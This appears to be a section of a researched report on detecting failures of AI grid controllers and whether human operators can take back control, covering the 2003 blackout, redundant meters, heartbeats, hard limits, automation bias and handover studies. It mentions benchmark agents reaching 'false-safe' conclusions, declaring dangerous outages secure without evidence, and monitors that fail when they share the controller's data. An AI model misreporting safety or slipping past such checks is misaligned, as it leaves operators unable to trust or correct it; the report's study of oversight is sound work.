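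Agents that could test actions on the simulator generally solved more cases than chatbots that had to give the whole sequence of actions at once. Teams of agents cost more than single agents and did not consistently do better. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model, design and case only once, although a language model may answer differently the next time.

They also left voltage limits out of the definition of success and reported voltages separately, so an agent could pass with some voltages outside the normal range. This is a serious omission after a blackout caused by high voltage. An agent had up to 40 minutes per case, while operators in 2003 had 30 minutes to make the network secure again after losing a line.

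An agent that gives up leaves the problem visible. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about what they call false-safe conclusions, in which an agent declares a dangerous situation secure without a calculation to support it. In their first test, agents must find the most dangerous double outages on a 39-node network, but may check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

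The researchers count 52 of the pairs as dangerous, and the false-safe score is the share of these that an agent fails to report with evidence. An agent may report only 20 pairs, so even a perfect agent would score 62 percent. The score is therefore useful for comparing agents but can't show that one is safe. The test also uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, but it does separate what an agent reports from what it has checked, which a utility couldn't do from the agent's final answer alone.

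## How to notice that the controller itself has failed

A central controller that has stopped sends no commands, but a healthy one may also send none for hours on a quiet day. Operators who use its output have some chance of noticing the difference. If nobody uses the output, the utility has to build failure detection into the design.

A controller can also keep running but act wrongly. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a case in which a company loaded a routine quarterly update to its network model that contained a translation error. Automatic generation control then sent invalid instructions to power stations, and the company's area control error moved outside its expected range.

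The controller can also work correctly but use wrong data about the network. If its records still show a line in service an hour after it tripped, it will calculate the flows for a network that no longer exists.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI controllers. It looks for causes in the controller's decision rule, its internal model of the process, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays that connect them. The paper prefers this to a search for broken parts because a control system can do harm while every part works as designed. The automatic load cuts in Spain are an example.

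A missing signal can reveal that a controller has stopped. A wrong action may show in the command or in its effect on the network. But to detect that the controller has a wrong estimate of the network's state, the utility needs a measurement that the controller did not use to make that estimate.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

Before the North American blackout of 2003, the alarm software at one utility stopped silently, and the state estimator at the organisation overseeing the region did not work for most of the afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed both failures from computer records, interviews and telephone transcripts.

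FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied the Cleveland and Akron area, received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new data accumulated until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the energy management system kept collecting correct readings and passing them to neighbouring companies, but it had no function to report that the alarm program had failed.

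The Midwest ISO (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the body that monitors the networks of several utilities. At about 12:15 its state estimator stopped producing acceptable results because its model still showed an out-of-service line as in service. While working on the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. The analyst fixed the problem by about 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

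MISO discovered the mistake at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and the model did not include that change either. Staff confirmed the line's status by telephone around 15:30 and had a working contingency analysis at 15:41.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line trips and recloses |
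| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephones FirstEnergy about that trip |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails |
| 14:54 | The standby server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP telephones again about the 14:27 trip |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and trips |
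| 15:36 | MISO telephones about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton touches a tree again and stays out |
| 15:42 | An operator tells FirstEnergy's computer staff that the alarms and displays are not working |
| 15:56 | PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, telephones about an overload on the Sammis-Star line |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star trips and the wider cascade begins |

The standby server failed because the automatic changeover copied the alarm program to it, still stalled. Each server failure automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. When the staff restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed every expected process running, and they assumed the problem was solved without asking the operators whether alarms were coming in.

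The failure had other visible signs. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, repeating the last valid measurement. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

Most of the useful warnings came by telephone. At 14:32 AEP called FirstEnergy's operators about a trip, but they had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. At 15:19 they replied that they had no alarms and saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, and a tree-trimming crew called about a fault it had just seen, though it named the wrong line. An operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm and 70 minutes after AEP's first call.

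According to the investigators' simulations, cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. They also wrote that by 15:46 it may have been too late for a large cut to help. Either way, the operators would have had to understand their situation much earlier than they did.

### The same afternoon without operators

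If FirstEnergy had been using a central controller that afternoon, with nobody in the control room, the outcome would have depended on where the controller got its data and which computers it ran on.

A controller on separate hardware that read breaker positions directly would probably have done better than the operators. The readings were correct, so it could have detected the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line within seconds, an hour before the cascade. It could then have calculated that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line. FirstEnergy's operators never made that calculation.

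A controller that ran on the two failed servers would have stopped at 14:54. One that waited for events from the alarm program would have kept running but done nothing, since no events arrived. In both cases, nobody would have been in the control room to answer AEP's later calls.

The operators used those calls badly, but the calls reached them independently of the alarm program and eventually helped reveal the failure. Someone at AEP and the staff at Perry had each noticed a discrepancy and thought it worth a call. If every utility in the region had automated its control room, those calls might never have come. A network of unattended controllers needs an automatic substitute, such as a program that compares the breaker operations at both ends of a shared line and raises an alarm when only one company has registered them.

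Removing people would also have prevented some of the errors, such as an analyst leaving MISO's trigger switched off. But someone still had to find out that the model had the wrong lines in service, and MISO settled that by phoning PJM.

### A monitor for the alarm system

North American rules now address the kind of silent alarm failure that occurred at FirstEnergy. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires transmission companies and the bodies that balance supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor", which notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC requires the same of reliability coordinators. With such a monitor, FirstEnergy's operators could have known soon after 14:14 that they could not rely on the absence of alarms, and could have checked readings by hand or asked neighbouring operators to watch the system for them.

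The requirement lets the company choose the method. A monitor that only checks whether the alarm program is running would have missed the problem at 15:08, when the program was running but producing nothing. A monitor on the same server may fail when the server does.

The rule covers the alarm processor, so an unattended controller could stop without triggering a notification if the alarms still worked. The notification also goes to operators, and if none are on shift, the utility has to decide who or what receives it. The pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff show that reaching a technician may not be enough, so the notification would need to start a simpler fallback control as well as summon a person.

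### What redundant meters can reveal

An alarm monitor can't detect a false picture, because the software may be in perfect order. The usual defence is bad-data detection, which state estimators carry out by comparing readings with one another. It starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown true quantities, H is a table that converts those quantities into the readings perfect meters would give, and e is the list of meter errors. The estimator knows z and H and looks for the x that fits best, written x̂. It then calculates the residual, the part of each reading that the estimate does not explain:

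r = z − Hx̂

In the simplest case, every meter measures the flow on the same line. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is the average of their readings. Suppose the true flow is 100 megawatts, a typical meter error is 5 megawatts, and one meter wrongly reads 130. The last column of the table divides each residual by its typical size when all the meters are working normally.

| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | Residual ÷ typical size |
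|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | 0 | No test possible |
| 100, 130 | 115 | −15, +15 | −4.2, +4.2 |
| 100, 100, 130 | 110 | −10, −10, +20 | −2.4, −2.4, +4.9 |

With one meter, the estimate equals the reading, so the residual is zero however wrong the meter is. Two meters can reveal a conflict, since a ratio above about 3 is usually considered suspicious, but their residuals are the same size, so either meter could be wrong. With three meters, only the faulty one exceeds the threshold, so the software can discard its reading of 130 and recalculate the flow as 100.

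Small errors go undetected. If two of three meters are exact, the third has to be wrong by about 18 megawatts before its ratio reaches 3. An error just below that size would shift the estimate by about 6 megawatts without raising an alarm, which could be enough to cause a wrong decision if the controller is working close to a line's limit.

The test also relies on most of the meters being right. If the true flow is 100 megawatts but all three meters share a calibration error and read 130, the residuals are zero and the estimate is 30 megawatts too high. If the true flow is 130 and two meters share a calibration error and read 100, the software will discard the only correct reading.

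Utilities rarely put three meters on one line. They get most of their redundancy from circuit laws, which relate the reading on one line to the readings on others. Meter coverage is uneven, and where meters are few, a single reading may be the only evidence for some quantity. Its residual will then always be zero, as in the first row of the table.

H also contains the list of lines in service, so a wrong record can produce large residuals even when every meter is accurate. This happened at MISO. The check caught the problem, since the estimator returned a result with an unacceptable error instead of a plausible but false one. But the check did not show which record to correct, and MISO had no reliable analysis for most of the afternoon.

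The same reasoning applies to any program that checks a controller. Suppose a line with a limit of 125 megawatts is carrying 110, but a faulty estimate puts the flow at 100. The controller proposes sending another 20 megawatts and calculates a new flow of 120. A separate checking program uses the same estimate, also gets 120, and approves. The line ends up carrying 130. Better arithmetic or a second checker with the same data would not catch the error. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reached the same conclusion from simulations of safety checks for AI agents on distribution networks: a check that relies on the agent's own evidence provides no independent assurance when that evidence is wrong.

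### How often control-centre software fails

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024 in which a North American control centre lost some or all of its software, up from 33 in 2023. In 27 of them, the centre completely lost its ability to monitor or control the network. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

The average outage from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes. NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992 percent of the time, or all but about 42 minutes per system per year. The true outage time is probably somewhat higher, because the count leaves out outages shorter than 30 minutes.

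NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) gives earlier figures. Companies reported 88 events in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020, with a median duration of about an hour and again no loss of load. Part of this decline probably reflects a change in reporting. A standard that took effect in April 2019 clarified that companies must report only a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes, and NERC believes many then stopped reporting partial losses, such as a failed state estimator. Reported SCADA failures rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020, even though total reports fell.

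Software faults were the largest cause of outages from 2020 to 2024, followed by communications and maintenance. Many of the cases are mundane. Some companies ran their main system at one control centre while the operators sat at another, and lost everything when the link failed, in some cases because a software licence had expired. *NERC Lessons Learned* (Dajewski, 2025) describes a company that did not replace a failed satellite clock, which left it with only one time source. When staff later installed a replacement, they configured it wrongly and lost all monitoring and control.

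In another case, a pair of firewalls switched over only partway, which interrupted the flow of data without stopping it completely. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, reports that operators noticed their screens had frozen. The company had no monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until it moved to its backup control centre. Software has more trouble detecting a failure like this than a complete loss of data, because some data still arrive.

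All these outages happened in companies with operators on shift, and the record is reassuring about that arrangement. Relays and governors keep working through an outage, and operators can telephone neighbours or send staff to substations. In 2003 FirstEnergy even lost automatic generation control twice, for about 15 minutes each time, with no apparent harm. But if the software lost in these outages had also been making the routine decisions, nobody would have made them for 77 minutes on average.

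How much that matters depends on timing. A utility with average availability would have one reported outage about every 22 months. If it also has ten storms a year, each lasting ten hours, and outages come at random, an outage will overlap with a storm about once in 140 years. Among 100 such utilities, an overlap would happen about every 17 months.

Outages may not come at random, however. FirstEnergy's program stalled while processing an alarm, and alarms come fastest when the network is in trouble.

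### Heartbeat signals

A heartbeat is a short message that a controller sends at fixed intervals to show that it is working. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiver raises an alarm or starts the fallback. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation on the loss of a link between control centres, recommends robust heartbeat protocols along with contingency plans.

The heartbeat interval and the number of missed messages that triggers an alarm determine how quickly the receiver detects a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a controller sends a heartbeat every two seconds and the link loses 1 percent of messages at random. If the receiver raises an alarm after two missed messages in a row, it will give about four false alarms a day. If it waits for three, it will give about one every 23 days and still detect a real stop within about six seconds.

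A program can keep sending heartbeats while its main function is stalled, as FirstEnergy's restart showed. A test that passes through the whole system is a better signal. For example, the utility could feed in a made-up event on a dummy breaker once a minute and check that the controller produces the right command. At FirstEnergy, a test like this on the alarm program would have failed within about a minute of the stall. The utility has to make sure that test commands can never reach real equipment.

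If two controllers that back each other up lose the link between them, each may register the other as failed, and both may start sending commands. Engineers call this split brain. PJM advises using more than two nodes, so that a controller cut off from the majority can give up control. A standby may also be faulty, as FirstEnergy's was. NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) recommends verifying that all of a standby's critical components work before switching to it.

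PJM also recommends keeping the servers at the same site as operations staff and assigning staff to the backup centre during routine operations. Both precautions make sense for a staffed control room, but they rely on the people an unattended design would remove.

### Independent sensors

The utility can measure the effect of each command to check whether it was right, which a heartbeat can't show. If the controller orders a wind farm to cut 15 megawatts, a meter there should show the drop, and the flow on the overloaded line should fall by roughly the predicted amount. A mismatch means the command didn't arrive, the equipment didn't respond, or the model is wrong. The faulty update to automatic generation control showed up similarly, through its effect on the area control error.

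Sensors are independent only if they do not share a cause of failure. Two meters on the same line may share a measuring transformer, a data cable or a clock. A neighbouring company's reading of the flow on a shared line usually depends on separate equipment for all three. On distribution networks, smart meters offer another check, since customers' voltages should rise and fall with the controller's estimate. Smart meters are plentiful, but the utility may receive their readings too late for anything faster than a periodic audit.

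More sensors also mean more disagreements, most of which will come from faulty meters, not controller failures. If a utility stopped its controller at every mismatch, the controller would rarely run. The utility could reserve the extra check for commands that would do serious harm if the controller's picture of the grid were wrong, such as closing a breaker or moving a heavily loaded line closer to its limit.

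### Hard limits outside the AI

Another remedy is a small, fixed program between the controller and the equipment that blocks certain commands regardless of why the controller issued them. It might reject any command to close a breaker with a work block on it, or to open a fourth breaker within ten minutes. Engineers can read and test every rule, as they can with a remedial action scheme.

Limits on the commands themselves, such as a maximum number of breaker operations, work even when the controller's estimate of the network's condition is wrong, because checking them doesn't require that estimate. But to enforce a limit such as "never load this line above 125 megawatts", the checking program needs the present flow, and if it takes that from the controller's estimate, it will approve the same mistake.

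It is hard to choose limits that block disastrous actions without also blocking necessary emergency ones. On 14 August 2003, a rule against cutting more than 500 megawatts of load at once would have blocked the one action that investigators think could have prevented the wider blackout, though the same rule would seem prudent on almost any other day. Fixed rules can also do damage when they work as designed. The Sammis-Star line had no fault, but its relay disconnected the line because it measured low voltage and very high current, a combination that resembles a short circuit.

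Limits on individual commands also fail to catch a series of acceptable steps that are dangerous together. Before the Iberian blackout, operators reconnected ten lines, and each reconnection raised the voltage a little. A program that checked each command separately would have had no reason to block any of them. It would have needed a limit on their total effect, and somebody would have had to think of that beforehand.

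### Trial running beside operators

Before a utility lets a controller act, it can run the controller on live data for months with its commands disconnected, while operators keep making the decisions. Staff then compare the controller's commands with the operators' decisions and investigate the differences. The trial exposes the controller to real meter faults, late data and outdated records, most of which simulators leave out.

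As with fault detectors, a trial without errors can establish a low error rate only for common cases. If a controller makes 400 decisions a day, a year without a serious error would put its rate of serious errors below about one in 49,000, with 95 percent confidence. But if it made only 300 of those decisions during severe storms, the rate in storms could still be as high as one in 100.

Because the controller's commands aren't carried out, the comparison also can't show how the network would have responded to them, or whether a later command would have corrected an earlier mistake or made it worse. And when the controller and the operators disagree, the operators may be wrong.

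A trial also tests only one version of the software. The faulty instructions to power stations followed a routine quarterly update, so a utility would need to run at least a short new trial after every change to the model. Software can fail in a new way even after years of service. FirstEnergy's system had worked beside operators since 1995 and had its last major update in 1998. Its alarm program had failed before, but according to the company it had never failed in this way until the afternoon of the blackout.

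## Whether people can take back control

In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators were running the network themselves, yet they took 88 minutes to tell their computer staff that nothing was updating. Under a central AI controller, the person who has to take over would have been watching the controller or doing another job. The case for automating routine decisions assumes that this person can handle the exceptional ones.

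*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways people can make an AI system safer. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots a bad decision and judges whether to override it. A utility relies on handover if it calls someone in only when the controller stops. If it keeps an operator on the loop, it also relies on error detection. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

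### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic argument against relying on handover is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mainly about process plants, argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator must also watch the automation and take over if it fails.
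3. Taking over requires skill and a current picture of the process, and people keep both only by doing the work.
4. The automation now does that work.
5. People are also bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong.
6. The operator therefore has a job that only someone still controlling the process could do well.

The third step covers two kinds of knowledge that people lose at different speeds. Long-term knowledge of how a process behaves fades over months or years, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that people build this knowledge by acting and learning from the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

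Suppose 20 operators make 20,000 decisions a year, or 1,000 each. If a controller takes over 99 percent of them, each operator is left with the ten most unusual. Operators who trained before the change can compare these with thousands of ordinary cases, which later recruits will not have handled. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, a utility that judges its handovers by the first few years will overestimate how well later ones will go.

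Operators lose track of the current state of the process much faster. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over without that preparation has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. FirstEnergy's operators apparently missed the flat lines on their paper charts in much the same way.

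Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's reasoning in real time if it weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, yet the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and plant experience, and so predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. Some of the argument applies only loosely to power networks. Bainbridge describes how unpractised operators overshoot when they adjust a process by hand, but grid operators mostly give separate orders and leave continuous adjustment to governors. The argument is also weaker where operators often have to intervene, because, as Bainbridge notes, frequent alarms give them plenty of practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely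 needs intervention, may require the most spending on training.

### What happens when the automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. They varied how much control people kept and found that loss of situation awareness depended heavily on it. People with less awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Intermediate levels of automation best preserved awareness and the ability to resume the task.

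This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The researchers ranked these degrees by how much of the work the machine did: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

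They then calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. A correlation of +1 means results always rose with more automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
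| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

The sharpest change came when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is uncertain because only a few of the six measured performance after a breakdown.

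On a power network, the state estimator and contingency analysis assess the situation and leave the choice of action to the operator. A closed-loop controller chooses and carries out the action itself. The 2014 results therefore suggest that a utility worried about handovers should let operators go on choosing some of the actions. They don't show how much worse a handover would go if operators didn't, because the results were ranked by whether differences were statistically significant, not by their size. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

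Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the predicted effect, and their performance when something failed did not get worse.

In that experiment, however, a valve in the plant failed. Wickens and colleagues pointed out in reply that the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working throughout. A comparable test on a power network would be a line trip with a working controller, when more automation ought to help. The handover premise concerns a failure of the controller itself. Wickens and colleagues also note that the study had only eight crews in each condition, and that the crews' own ratings of feeling out of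 the loop did rise with automation.

The experiment did not test a handover, and the meta-analysis mostly covers students doing simplified tasks. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether the effect applies to real workplaces.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It affects operators who approve or supervise decisions, even if they never have to take over.

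*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on identification tasks. Both groups received AI advice that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong on easy tasks, the public followed it an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjustment for differences such as experience with AI.

Professional operators may do better still. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In three of the others, experts did a task from their own work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts a suitable task.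 The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from people who had no reason to check the AI's advice.

The effort needed to correct an AI system's mistakes also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) explains how researchers can run such a test by writing the supposed AI suggestions themselves, in this case about emissions figures, so that they know exactly where the errors are.

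A control room can easily recreate the conditions that made people careless. If an operator can accept a switching plan with one click but has to draft a replacement by hand, refusing takes far more work than accepting, and operators have little time for that work during a storm. A utility could reduce this difference by having the software also prepare an alternative, as GridOptions does.

These experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. Participants gave their own answer in every trial, and errors were common enough for researchers to count. An operator supervising a good controller might go weeks without encountering an error.

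### Tests with grid operators

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is studying how operators of electricity networks, railways and air traffic work with AI. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes the project's electricity case, in which the operator monitors the network in five-minute steps and looks a few hours ahead for overloads. The AI recommends an action and shows its predicted effect and a confidence level. The operator can accept it, ask for an explanation, or use a simulator to look for another action.

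In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help and four needed some assistance. The average score was 90 out of 100. Three of the eight then used the tool freely and, in further questionnaires, rated its usability at about 92 out of 100 and the workload at zero. The average trust score for all eight was 69.

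Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. It therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. A workload of zero is welcome in an evening planning task, but on its own it could mean either that operators checked the advice efficiently or that they did not check it at all.

The last steps in using GridOptions are to open a drawing of the substation and look at the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the actions, presumably from doing the job. A newcomer who skipped them would not have that knowledge, which fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators.

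AI4REALNET has prepared more demanding tests. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary of the project's work up to September 2025 from the European Commission's research service CORDIS, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but no results from operators. The project runs until 31 March 2027, according to the research catalogue AIODP. The most useful result would be the share of an AI controller's errors that trained operators catch when errors are rare.

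### When a better controller gives a worse result

The share of errors an operator catches can matter as much as the quality of the controller. Suppose a controller makes 100 errors a year. An operator who knows it is unreliable pays close attention and catches 90 percent of them, leaving 10 uncaught. The utility then buys a better controller that makes only 20 errors a year. Because it is nearly always right, the operator stops paying close attention and catches only 30 percent, leaving 14 uncaught.

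The better controller gives the better result only if

20 × (1 − c) < 10

where c is the share of errors that its supervisor catches. The supervisor has to catch more than half.

| Errors per year | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 | 70% | 6 |
| 8 | 0% | 8 |

As the last row shows, a controller with fewer than 10 errors a year does better than the original arrangement even if nobody supervises it. Supporters of full automation can therefore avoid this problem by building a controller more than ten times as reliable as the first one. A controller only five times as reliable would make the supervisor inattentive but would still need supervision.

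The West Point cadets would have easily met the threshold, since they rejected more than 90 percent of the wrong advice on easy tasks. But if the controller gives 50,000 commands a year, its 20 errors amount to one in every 2,500 commands, and the experiment does not show how well the cadets would have done if errors were that rare.

The example also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that every error the supervisor notices is corrected in time. If the supervisor notices 70 percent of the errors but is too late to correct half of those, 13 errors take effect, and the better controller again gives the worse result. The remaining errors may also be more harmful than average, because a controller that no longer makes simple mistakes can still make ones that are hard to recognise.

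A utility could measure c by adding fake wrong proposals to the operator's queue, with their commands disconnected from any equipment. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Rare, clearly explained tests might avoid that. They would at least give the utility a measurement instead of a guess, and it could stop relying on its supervisors if c were 30 percent.

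### Why handover is hard on a grid

A driver who doesn't trust a self-driving car can pull over. Many factories can also stop, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. A power network is more like an aircraft in flight, which has to stay under control. If a controller shut down the network as a precaution, it would cause a blackout, which it is meant to prevent.

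Partial disconnection has the same drawback. Cutting off 100,000 customers may keep the power on for the rest, but those 100,000 still lose it. In the Iberian blackout, disconnections even made the overvoltage worse.

The closest a central controller can come to a safe stop is to freeze, leaving every power station on its last instruction while a person takes over. How long this is safe depends on what is changing. For example, demand on an isolated 60-hertz network might be rising by 3,000 megawatts an hour, with 30,000 megawatts of generators whose governors have the typical 5 percent setting and room to increase output. After a 15-minute freeze, the governors are covering 750 megawatts, or 2.5 percent of that capacity, and the frequency has dropped by a tolerable 0.075 hertz. After an hour it has dropped by 0.3 hertz, which is serious but not enough to trigger automatic load cuts.

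Line limits leave less room for error. Governors raise output at any generator with spare capacity, regardless of which lines will carry the power. A line at 98 percent of its limit when the controller froze could be overloaded a few minutes later.

People often need more time than they have. If operators take 15 to 30 minutes to understand what a process is doing, as Bainbridge reports, someone new to the situation might just meet the 30-minute limits on some transmission actions but would miss the five-minute limit for severe frequency deviations. In Spain, a person would have had 22 seconds to act after the Granada transformer tripped.

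Bainbridge points out that a person usually has to take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and may have neither. Automatic control can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If voltage on a network is creeping upwards, a controller may connect one reactor after another and keep every reading normal. It hands over when it has no reactors left, leaving the operator with a serious problem and no reactors to correct it. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should monitor unusual movements even while correcting them. A controller could, for example, report how many reactors it has in reserve and call the operator when half are in use.

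Handover to an operator is still possible on distribution lines. If FLISR software can't find a safe plan after a fault, the customers who have lost supply must wait for an operator to work one out, but the situation seldom gets worse in the meantime. The assumption that people can handle exceptional cases is therefore fairly sound for restoring local supply, provided somebody has kept in practice, and weakest for fast events on the transmission network.

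### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to US government investigators. The attackers also overwrote the software in devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.

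The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. More than two months later, crews still had to operate some of the breakers by hand.

This is good evidence for keeping the ability to operate manually, and it shows what that requires. The companies needed breakers that a person could operate on the spot, enough crews to reach them, a way to give orders without the control system, and people who knew what could safely be connected. A utility that automates its control room may lose all of these through routine cost-cutting, without deciding to give them up. For example, it might cut field staff because remote switches have made them look idle.

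An automatic fallback would have failed if it had run on the computers the attackers controlled or sent its commands through the devices they had disabled. People with vehicles and telephones did not depend on those computers or devices.

But the Ukrainian crews were restoring supply after the harm had begun, and the transmission network was still live. They did not have to stop a cascade or restart power stations. The case is evidence for having people who can repair the damage within hours, but it is little evidence about whether an operator could take over from a failing controller within minutes. No AI was involved, and the staff had not spent years watching software do their work.

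### Simulators and manual shifts

Simulator training is the usual response to the loss of skill. Pilots rely on it, and some grid operators already have it. PNNL, a US national laboratory, gave simulator training to operators from four utilities, and the trainer periodically interrupted with questions to measure their situational awareness. A utility could use the same method to compare operators who have been controlling the network themselves with operators who have been watching an automated controller.

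No simulator, whatever its budget, can reproduce an unknown fault. Before April 2025, a European training department would have had no overvoltage blackout to copy. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies and giving practice on rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Drilling people in procedures is not enough, because procedures can't cover every case and the operator is there to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also criticizes engineers who treat variation in human performance as a defect to train away. It argues that few of the usual remedies would work without that variation.

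Training also takes staff time. If 20 operators each spend one day a month in a simulator, that adds up to 240 working days a year, more than one full-time post. A utility that automated because it couldn't find enough experienced operators would have to count this against the savings.

Regular manual control is the other way to maintain operators' skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, and said that managers who found this laughable would have to provide a simulator. On a power network, one hour in a twelve-hour shift would give operators about 8 percent of the decisions. It would expose them to real consequences and data errors and keep their picture of the network current, which a simulator does less well.

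If a utility schedules hours of manual control to keep its operators in practice, it will probably choose calm weather, when slower decisions harm customers least. Operators would then get little practice with the hard cases. The utility could instead have them run one area at a time by hand, in all weathers, and change the area every week. Customers in that area would sometimes wait longer for power after a fault, but the utility would always have a few operators in practice and could continually compare their performance with the controller's.

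Keeping operators involved in decisions helps preserve their skills without special training sessions. According to Koster, TenneT's programme for its future control room aims to strengthen operators' abilities over time, not to "deskill" them. This aim is easier to meet with a tool that proposes plans than with a controller that carries them out.

### Warnings before the handover

A controller that could warn the operator before it faced a situation it couldn't handle would give the operator time to prepare. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a framework by Marot and other researchers in which an AI assistant raises an alarm ahead of time when its confidence in its actions is low. A 2026 AI4REALNET presentation lists an alarm function as part of the project's software platform.

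The warning has to come early enough for a person to act on it. Using a wind forecast, a controller might find at noon that it has no good plan for the evening peak, which leaves a person hours to find one. It might give 20 minutes' warning of a gradual overload. It cannot warn of a lightning strike, but it could report beforehand that the network had entered a condition in which the controller would have no good response to one.

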